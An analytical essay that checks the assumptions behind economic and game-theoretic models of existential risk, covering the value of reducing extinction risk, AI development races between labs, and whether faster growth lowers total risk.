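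For each path, they calculate how much risk a planner would accept rather than stay with 1.75% growth and no risk from AI. The first two columns of results below are theirs, for a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30% a year. They regard a risk aversion of 1.5 as realistic. The last two columns repeat the calculation with Jones's value for a year of life.

| Time path | Log utility | Risk aversion 1.5 | Log utility, $v_0 = 6$ | Risk aversion 1.5, $v_0 = 6$ |
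|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 59% | 16% |
| Chance of extinction after 50 years | Any | 1.2% | Any | 68% |
| Certain extinction, earliest date | 42 years | 196 years | 34 years | 63 years |
| Hazard with an upper limit, highest limit | 1.7% a year | 0.009% a year | 2.3% a year | 0.5% a year |

The recalculation matters because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, so the value of life depends on how far today's consumption lies above that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That figure looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

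With a risk aversion of 1.5, that multiple makes a year of life worth 432 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's consumption level. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. For it to be worth 6 years of consumption again at a risk aversion of 1.5, consumption must be 16 times subsistence. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction then rises from 0.28% to 16%.

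Growiec and Prettner conclude that at realistic risk aversion a planner would probably reject AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe. They call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but their tables vary only the growth rate, the discount rate and the risk aversion, and all the results start from the same level of consumption. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the ceiling on utility still makes the planner more cautious on every time path, but the requirement that AI be "almost completely safe" is far too strong.

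The calculations also don't test a bounded hazard that rises gradually. Growiec and Prettner chose a curve on which the hazard is already at 90% of its upper limit when the AI takes over and practically reaches the limit within a few years. The last row of the table is therefore close to a test of a constant hazard, and its entries in the last two columns are calculated as if the hazard were constant.

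For a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, they conclude that a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would never develop the AI. That can't be literally true in their model, because the planner prefers AI when it is perfectly safe and so must also accept it when the hazard is small enough. With their values, the cut-off is an initial hazard of about 0.004% a year, which was too small for their numerical method to find.

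The effect of patience on acceptable risk also depends on the utility curve. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction because it cares more about the wealth that follows. Their results support this for logarithmic utility, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility is bounded in this case, so an ordinary future is nearly as good as a rich one. Patient people care more about having a long future at all, so they are less willing to risk it for extra wealth.

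Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what safety is worth are more robust. Under logarithmic utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the figure is still 80%. Both figures assume that the risk is removed completely. Growiec and Prettner infer from such figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that conclusion also requires some evidence of how much risk the extra spending would remove.

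### A century's risk and a century's value

The second model puts a value on reducing existential risk. The philosopher David Thorstad uses it in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the common combination of believing that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The first belief naturally seems to support the second.

His starting point, the Simple Model, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, which here has nothing to do with the value of a year of life. Every century carries the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

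$$W = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose an action removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival brings the value of this century, $v$, and then a future worth $v(1-r)/r$, which together come to $v/r$. The gain is

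$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

A higher $r$ gives the action more danger to remove but also shortens the future it protects, and these two effects cancel. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and no action of this kind can be worth more than one century.

If the action removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism about risk makes the action less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth $0.01v/r$, which is $0.05v$ at a risk of 20% and $5v$ at 0.2%.

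Thorstad also lets the action reduce risk in every century. When $r$ is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Both values rise as $r$ falls, so pessimism about risk still does not strengthen the case for reducing it.

Growth in value is a harder test. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth $0.5v$ at a risk of 20%. The same cut is worth $4.5v$ if value grows with the square of that number, and $60.5v$ if it grows with the cube. At a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth about 50,000$v$ under quadratic growth and 75 million $v$ under cubic growth, so it is again worth more if risk is low, as optimists believe.

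Exponential growth removes the limit. When $r$ is 20%, the expected value of the future is infinite if each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, or only about 0.22% more a year. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% a year, income per person would exceed $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

But growth can matter even if it eventually stops. If every century after this one were worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about $80v$, even with a constant risk of 20%. Polynomial growth from today's level rules out such a jump. The claim that reducing risk has only modest value is therefore less robust than the claim that pessimism does not increase that value.

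### If the danger passes

The assumption of constant risk matters most. Many pessimists believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end if people learn to control their new technologies. To model this, let the risk be $r$ for the first $N$ centuries, including this one, and a much lower $r_l$ after that. A future that starts at the lower risk is worth $V_{safe} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$.

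The action still raises the chance of surviving this century by $fr$. What follows survival has two parts, the remaining dangerous centuries and the safe future, which people reach with probability $(1-r)^{N-1}$ once they have survived this century. The gain is

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{safe}$$

Suppose $r$ is 20%, $f$ is 10%, and later risk is 0.1% per century. The safe future is then worth $999v$. For $N = 2$, the first term is $0.036v$ and the second is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 999v$, or $15.98v$, for a total of $16.0v$. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for this case, but his formula and table give 16.) For $N = 20$, the chance of surviving the other 19 dangerous centuries is 1.4%. The second term falls to $0.29v$ and the total to $0.39v$.

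| Later risk per century | $N=2$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=20$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6$v$ | 0.9$v$ | 0.4$v$ | 0.1$v$ | 0.1$v$ |
| 0.1% | 16$v$ | 8.3$v$ | 2.8$v$ | 0.4$v$ | 0.1$v$ |
| 0.01% | 160$v$ | 82$v$ | 27$v$ | 3.0$v$ | 0.1$v$ |

In the Simple Model, the same action is worth $0.1v$. A large gain therefore requires both a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards.

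The change can also reverse the conclusion about pessimism, depending on how long the danger lasts. With $N = 2$ and later risk at 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth $2.0v$ if the present risk is 2% and $16v$ if it is 20%, so pessimists about the present have more reason to reduce risk. With $N = 20$, the same cut is worth $1.4v$ at a risk of 2%, $1.9v$ at 5% and $0.4v$ at 20%. When the safe future accounts for most of the total value, the gain rises with $r$ until $r$ reaches $1/N$ and then falls.

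### Will the risk fall?

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He replies to the constant-risk model that humanity may leave the dangerous period by becoming wiser. He compares humanity to a young person who has not yet learned prudence, patience and self-discipline, and thinks humanity as a whole could acquire these virtues even if individuals change little.

Thorstad objects that nobody has shown how such virtues would reduce risk by enough, which in the example above means a 200-fold fall, from 20% to 0.1%. He takes unity as a test case. A world government would represent 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India. Unity would therefore give countries with at least 5% of the world's population at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. But 20 times as much motivation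 could reduce the risk by more or less than 20 times, so the calculation shows that unity does not guarantee safety, but not that it would be insufficient.

Settling other planets might also end the danger. It would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. Most of his one-in-six estimate of total risk comes from human activity, especially engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonies on Mars would stop either. Distances between stars might give people years of warning, but settling many star systems would take millennia, too late to prevent the damage from a long dangerous period. An economic argument that risk will fall depends on whether faster growth lowers total risk.

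Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by giving a single actor enough control to manage all the other risks. This is a serious omission, because AI is one of the main reasons for thinking that present risk is high, and AI might also make later centuries much safer if people survive it.

Another reply is that even a small chance that risk will fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and later risk is 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that the Simple Model is right. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 10% of $160v$ plus 90% of $0.1v$, or about $16v$, almost all of it from the favourable case. The total falls below $1v$ only if the chance of that case is less than about 0.6%, and the arguments against expecting wisdom or space settlement to lower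 risk do not justify such a low probability.

Uncertainty does not always help in this way. Suppose that risk is constant but unknown, with equal chances of being 20% or 0.1% per century. People who survive ten centuries will have good evidence that they live in the safer world, and their estimate of the risk will have fallen from 10% to about 2%. A lower estimate does not have the same effect as a time of perils, which requires the risk itself to fall. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$ in either world, and so $fv$ on average. Multiplying the average risk by the average length of the future would give a figure about 50 times too high, because the high risk and the long future belong to different worlds.

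### Twenty combinations

*How bad would human extinction be?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tests more of these forms together, combining several time paths of risk with several paths of value to make 20 scenarios. The paths include exponentially falling risk, cubic growth in value, and logistic growth in value, which levels off. Readers can change the numbers or add their own paths in an interactive notebook.

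In all 20 scenarios, the value of reducing risk is finite, even over an infinite future. Rethink Priorities infer that a tiny probability assigned to one scenario cannot overwhelm all the others. A scenario with infinite value would do so at any nonzero probability, but one with a large enough finite value can also do so at a small probability. If the danger ends after two centuries and later risk is one in a million per century, a 10% cut in risk now is worth about 16,000$v$. A 1% chance of this scenario contributes $160v$ to the expected value, far more than the Simple Model contributes at any probability.

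Rethink Priorities also replace the single dangerous period with a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones. This assumption is more general than a time of perils, and it can remove most of the gain. Suppose that two centuries at 20% risk alternate for ever with eight centuries at 0.1%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about $0.45v$, compared with $16v$ for a single dangerous period of the same length. The larger value requires risk to stay low after the present danger ends.

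The value of an action in their scenarios also depends on its persistence, the length of time for which it continues to reduce risk. In the case with 20 dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth $0.39v$ if it lasts for one century and $7.9v$ if it lasts for all 20. Rethink Priorities tentatively conclude that great value requires fairly high persistence, which may be implausible. That conclusion does not hold for every path of risk, because if the danger lasts only two centuries, even a cut that lasts for one can be worth $16v$ or more.

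A relative cut in risk is worth $fv$ for any constant $r$, even when $r$ is uncertain. The claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk still holds under polynomial growth in value and under permanent cuts in risk, but it fails when the danger is short and does not return. Whether reducing risk has astronomical value remains open, because that depends mainly on risk and value in centuries for which there is no evidence yet.

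## Changing who acts and what they know: models of an AI race

Jones and Thorstad both treat humanity as a single decision-maker. But several companies and governments develop AI, and each may take risks because it expects the others to. Modeling this requires at least two players, so changing the utility curve in a single-player model isn't enough.

Modellers can change the structure of such a game by adding players, changing players' moves or what they know, making the harm private or shared, or allowing many rounds. These changes often alter what the old parameters mean, so comparing numbers between models can mislead. The cleanest test is a new model that contains the old one as a special case, because any difference must then come from the added part. Otherwise, modellers can compare only the direction of each effect.

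### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) claims that a race to build AI becomes more dangerous the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. This is surprising, since one might expect teams to be more reckless when they don't know how far a rival has progressed.

In their model, each team's capability $c$ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum $m$. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. Here $e$ is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

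Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If $m$ is 10, that rarely makes up for a difference in capability, but if $m$ is 0.5, it always does.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that two teams know both capabilities and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the laggard must set its own safety just below $s-\Delta$, which gives it a payoff of about $s-\Delta$. Staying behind gives it $(1-e)s$. Overtaking therefore does not pay as long as $es \le \Delta$. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

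$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The laggard stays just behind, which stops the leader from adding further precautions.

To find the average risk, one weights each lead by how often it occurs. The gap between two random capabilities has density $2(m-\Delta)/m^2$, so small gaps are the most common. With $x = e/m$ and $x$ no greater than 1,

$$\text{risk} = \int_0^{e}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)\frac{2(m-\Delta)}{m^2}\,d\Delta = x - \frac{x^2}{3}$$

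Now suppose that neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same $s$ and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/m$. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by $s-(1-e)s$, or $es$, so the better chance of winning adds $\varepsilon es/m$. But the cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and loss are equal when $s = m/(2e)$. The risk is then $1 - 1/(2x)$ if $x$ is above one half, and zero below that.

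At $x=1$ the risk is 67% with full information and 50% with none. At $x=0.5$ it is 42% with full information and zero with none. Both formulas agree with the general formulas Armstrong and colleagues give for $n$ teams.

Knowledge makes some races safer. At $x=1$, a fully informed leader is safer than an ignorant team whenever its lead exceeds half of $m$, which happens in a quarter of races. The remaining races are closer, and the closest are almost certain to end in disaster.

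### Knowing only one's own capability

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case of private information, in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability $c$ chooses $s = c/(1+e(n-1))$, capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The result now depends on $e$ and $m$ separately, not just on their ratio. The table uses the report's formulas.

| Enmity $e$ | Maximum capability $m$ | Teams | No information | Private | Full |
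|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.0% | 27% |

Algebra shows that complete ignorance is no worse than the alternatives for every allowed $e$, $m$ and $n$, so this part of the claim has full parameter robustness.

The claim about rivals' capabilities does not always hold. When $e$ and $m$ are both 0.5, teams that already know their own capability become safer if they also learn their rivals'. The same is true for any number of teams whenever $m \le e < 1$. Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the report that public information can be safer than private when enmity and $m$ are low, but they omit this exception from the abstract and conclusion.

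Adding teams raises the risk when teams have no information or full information. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk, as the last two rows show, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this by letting firms pledge, before the race, a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity is then multiplied by $0.5/0.8$, or 0.625. For two fully informed teams with $e$ and $m$ at 1, the risk drops from 67% to 49%. If nobody pledges anything, the model is the same as the original, so the pledge alone explains the difference.

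*The IAEA Solution* adds a bargaining move, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Adding luck

In the original race, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the two-team model but lets the side with the lower score win by luck. If the scores differ by $g$, the side with the higher score wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-kg})$, where $k$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $k$ is zero, each side is equally likely to win, and as $k$ grows the model approaches the original.

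Luck matters most when the teams are equally capable. In the original model, two such teams take no precautions if they know they are equal. When luck is added, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by only $k/4$ per unit, so the benefit of a better chance of winning balances the added risk of disaster at $s = 2/(ke)$. If $ke$ is 2 or less, both teams take full precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead comes closer to guaranteeing victory. They also find that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. With public information, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The first effect outweighs the second as luck becomes more important. So the original warning about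 learning a rival's capability applies at most to highly decisive races.

The advantage of complete ignorance over full information lasts longer. Solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues with $e$ and $m$ both set to 1 gives the following risks.

| Decisiveness $k$ | No information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| No luck | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 42% | 66% |
| 3 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

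The race is safer when laboratories don't know how capable they are, until luck removes the danger altogether. That ignorance is hard to arrange, though, because each laboratory would have to be unaware of its own capability as well as its rivals'.

In the no-information case, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls as enmity rises, as in the original. They write that safety also falls as the number of states rises, but their formula covers only two states.

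### Races that last many rounds

In these models, a team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race over many rounds, in which teams imitate whichever strategy has earned the most. Safe teams spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams move at a higher speed $q$ but lose all their winnings with probability $p$.

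In a short race the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. If both teams are unsafe, they finish $q$ times as fast, so each earns $(1-p)q$ times as much per round as it would if both were safe. Safety is better for both when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{q}$$

But a lone unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. Imitation favours safety only if a safe team does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against a safe rival it gets half the prize, and against an unsafe rival it gets nothing. An unsafe team gets $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)q/2$ of the prize per round in the same two cases. This gives a stricter condition,

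$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3q}$$

With $q$ at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though every team would be better off if all developed safely. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94% and the lower stays at 33%, so having more teams again makes the race more dangerous.

This model has no separate parameter for enmity. The loser gets none of the prize, which corresponds to fixing enmity at 1. Teams do not learn each other's capabilities, but they can observe each other's conduct, and some act safely at first and then copy their rival's last move.

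The conditional strategy does not help in a short race, because its threshold is the same 78%. It helps in a long race, where the income from each round dominates. With a safety cost of 1, a shared income of 4 per round, $q = 1.5$ and no outside monitoring, unconditional safety spreads only if the risk of disaster exceeds 64%, but conditional safety spreads above 25%. Knowing a rival's actions can therefore make a race safer, even if knowing its capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

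Han and colleagues also test shared harm by letting a disaster destroy the winnings of safe teams too. They find that the thresholds for a short race do not change and conclude that the results are robust. But a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has no prize left to destroy, so the test was almost certain to give this result. If a disaster instead made each team lose its winnings plus an amount equal to the whole prize, the first threshold would fall from 33% to 11%. The recommendation to allow unsafe development at lower risks therefore does not apply to existential risk.

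Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, changed which teams compete with each other. In the earlier version, every team can compete with every other. When they placed the teams on a regular grid, with four rivals each, the results barely changed. When they used networks in which a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development became much rarer across almost the whole range of parameters. They infer that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of well-connected firms. The teams differ only in their connections, so the result does not show what happens when some are more capable than others.

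### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, changes the decision from how safe to be to when to deploy. Deployment costs $I$ and works with probability $\pi$, in which case the first player to deploy gets a prize $V$ and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose $D$. The payoffs are

$$\text{first} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second} = -(1-\pi)D$$

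Being first is better whenever $\pi V > I$. The $D$ term appears on both sides and cancels, so a bigger catastrophe does not delay deployment.

Let $I$ be 1, $\pi$ be 50% and $D$ be 10. Players deploy once the prize exceeds 2, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 22. If $D$ rises to 100, players still deploy once the prize exceeds 2, but the suicide region extends to 102 and the planner would wait until 202.

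The calculation compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. With a prize of 10 and $D = 10$, the first to deploy expects $-1$ and the other $-5$, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A player who expects the rival to hold back would therefore rather wait too. The result depends on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy.

Tan defends it by assuming that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one from the RAND Corporation, in which players decide beforehand whether to race, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's thresholds come from payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out another reason a player might deploy early, which is fear that the rival will do so later, once deployment has become profitable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development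 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that danger alone does not deter players, since their unsafe choices varied with the state of the race rather than the level of risk.

$D$ cancels in Tan's model because a disaster harms every player and the risk is the same whoever deploys. A disaster also harms every team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but $D$ does not cancel there because a team that cuts its safety makes the disaster more likely. If each player in Tan's model instead believes that its own AI is safer, a larger $D$ makes it more willing to deploy. When $D$ is 10, a player that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 45% needs a prize of only 1 to deploy, instead of 2.

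Making the harm private restores deterrence. A liability of $2D$, payable only by the player who deploys, would raise the threshold from 2 to 22, the planner's threshold. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe.

The effect of rivalry does not change direction. If the second player gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4, and with equal shares nobody rushes to deploy. Tan argues that $D$ would also cancel with more than two players, but does not derive whether they would deploy sooner. He also argues informally that proof that a rival is far behind would calm the race, while proof that it is close to success could set off a sprint, much as in the model with luck.

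### Racing or pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that self-interest could lead states to stop developing superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing is perfectly safe, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss $1-W$ and a catastrophe $-C$. The parameter $\sigma$, the inverse of decisiveness, controls the role of luck.

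For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for $C$.

| Winner's advantage $W$ | Luck $\sigma$ | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. A worse catastrophe, weaker rivalry and a larger role for luck all favour a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations it only makes the better-placed state less certain to win. Drawing on the 2013 model, they conjecture that uncertainty about the gap between the states would help and that more players would hurt.

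They present a catastrophe that outweighs the benefit of winning as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. Rescaling the payoffs shows otherwise. Adding $C$ to every payoff and dividing by $1+C$ turns a safe win into 1, a catastrophe into 0 and a safe loss into $1 - W/(1+C)$. This is the original payoff scheme with

$$e = \frac{W}{1+C}$$

Making the catastrophe worse is therefore equivalent to lowering enmity, and any $e$ below 1 already made disaster worse than losing. With $W$ at 1, a $C$ of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39.

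Apart from luck, the real difference is the list of moves. States in this model can only pause completely or accept a 15% risk. If a state could also cut its safety by one percentage point, then with $W$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.1, a mutual pause would be stable only if $C$ exceeded about 3.8, rather than 1.6. Small violations are more tempting because the first bit of extra speed raises the chance of winning the most for each point of risk. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, and list a third option as future work. Their conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's interest still holds with the extra move, but only if the catastrophe is much worse or there is a way to detect small violations.

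### Knowing a capability and sharing it

In the original model, the most dangerous pair is two fully informed teams with equal capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if AI companies all publish their findings immediately, which also makes them equal, they slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. The results differ because Gan's companies keep sharing throughout the race, so none can gain a lead by going faster, whereas equally capable teams in the original model can still win by dropping precautions.

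With illustrative numbers, three companies that share nothing get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize slows them, so rivalry speeds them up, as it usually does. Adding companies strengthens each one's incentive to race. Each may still devote a smaller share of its computing power to research, but total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

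Gan also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slow pace. This is the opposite of the 2013 warning about information. Restraint over time depends on each firm being able to see whether the other is also holding back. A model in which teams choose their safety level only once cannot capture this.

The table compares the main claims across the models.

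| Claim | Holds in | Fails or reverses in | Not tested, or only argued, in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing nothing is safer than knowing every capability | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues, for $e=m=1$ unless luck removes all risk | – | Han and colleagues; Tan; Roussel and colleagues |
| Learning rivals' capabilities, as well as one's own, adds danger | Armstrong and colleagues, if $m$ is high; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if decisiveness is high | Armstrong and colleagues, if $m \le e < 1$; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if decisiveness is lower; Fudenberg and Koh | Han and colleagues; Tan; Roussel and colleagues |
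| Fiercer rivalry adds danger | Armstrong and colleagues; Bova and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Tan; Roussel and colleagues; Gan | – | Han and colleagues; Cimpeanu and colleagues |
| More players add danger | Armstrong and colleagues, with no or full information; Han and colleagues, in short races; Gan, in the calculated cases | Armstrong and colleagues, with private information and high $m$ | Tan; Roussel and colleagues |
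| A worse shared catastrophe makes players more careful | Armstrong and colleagues, through lower $e$; Roussel and colleagues | Tan | Han and colleagues |

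## Finding the assumption behind a result: does faster progress raise total risk?

The race models differ in several ways, so when two of them disagree, it can be hard to tell which difference is responsible. Finding out requires changing one assumption at a time until the conclusion fails. If the new assumption is reasonable, the one it replaced is a driving assumption.

The tester first lists every assumption the derivation uses, including those modellers seldom state, such as whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. The tester then removes or reverses one assumption at a time, keeps the rest, derives the conclusion again, and records whether it holds, weakens, disappears or reverses. If the conclusion fails, the tester works out how much the assumption had to change to make it fail, because that is the quantity to seek evidence about. Finally, the tester changes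 assumptions in pairs, since two changes that have little effect separately can matter together.

Most assumptions in a toy model are false, and many are harmless. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1956 that all theory depends on assumptions that are not quite true, but the crucial ones, to which the conclusions are sensitive, should be reasonably realistic. He was criticising growth models in which any departure from balance grew worse. That instability disappeared when he let firms substitute labour for capital.

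One claim to test this way is that faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run. *Existential Risk and Growth* argued for this in a preliminary draft (Aschenbrenner 2019). Aschenbrenner has since rewritten the paper with the economist Philip Trammell, and its assumptions have changed.

### Passing through danger faster

New technologies can be dangerous, so slowing progress seems the safer course. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which it isn't. The hazard rate $h$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$, which covers dangerous and protective inventions alike. If $A$ grows at a rate $g$, society spends a time $dA/(gA)$ at each level, so the cumulative hazard over the whole future is

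$$H = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{h(A)}{gA}\,dA$$

Doubling $g$ halves $H$, whatever the shape of $h(A)$. A 25% chance of surviving for ever becomes 50%.

Suppose that technology is harmless for the next 50 years, then carries a hazard of 5% a year for 20 years, and is harmless again after that. The cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period begins after 25 years and lasts 10, and the chance of survival rises to 61%.

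A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that this still holds if risk is low today and a very high peak lies ahead. In the basic model, the height of the peak does not change the direction of the effect, because doubling the speed halves the hazard from a high peak too. But the timing matters to anyone who cares mainly about the near future, since doubling the speed in the example cuts the chance of surviving the next 50 years from 100% to 61%.

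The result also requires $H$ to be finite. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at either speed. A lasting change in the pattern of growth can sometimes make survival possible in such cases. In one example, the hazard starts at 1% a year and is inversely proportional to $A$. If $A$ grows each year by 1% of its starting level, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain. If $A$ instead grows by 1% a year compounded, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is again 37%.

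Stopping progress keeps the hazard at its present level forever, which also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs a second time, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

The table shows what doubling the speed does when one assumption of the basic model changes.

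| Assumption changed | Effect of doubling the speed |
|---|---|
| None | Cumulative hazard halves |
| Technology never becomes safe enough | None, because catastrophe is certain |
| Half the hazard comes from making each advance, at any speed | Cumulative hazard falls by a quarter |
| All of it does | None |
| Half does, and it doubles for each advance at double speed | Cumulative hazard rises by a quarter |
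| Protection improves with the calendar, not with technology | Cumulative hazard can fall or rise |

A temporary boom is different. If technology jumps ahead for ten years and then drops back to its old path, society spends ten years at a higher level of technology without skipping any dangerous levels. If the hazard at that level is 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%, the boom adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard.

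### When the advance itself is dangerous

The basic model contains only state risk, which builds up with time spent in a condition. Asteroids are the standard example in *state vs step risk*, since a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. A laboratory experiment with a 1% chance of destroying the world carries the same risk whether it is run in 2030 or 2040.

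Faster progress therefore leaves transition risk unchanged as long as each experiment is equally dangerous at any speed. Removing the risk would require giving up the experiments permanently. But faster progress may make each experiment more dangerous, for instance because people have less time to study one result before they run the next experiment.

Let $m$ be the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, and let $H_S$ and $H_T$ be the cumulative hazards from state and transition risk at today's speed. If the transition risk of each advance is proportional to speed, then

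$$H(m) = \frac{H_S}{m} + H_T\,m$$

This is smallest when $m = \sqrt{H_S/H_T}$. With $H_S$ at 0.4 and $H_T$ at 0.1, the safest speed is twice today's. With the two values swapped, the safest speed is half today's. In both cases, moving to the safest speed raises the chance of survival from 61% to 67%.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* says that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes this passage and concludes that waiting for a calmer environment is misguided. That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate could be positive and still well below the present one.

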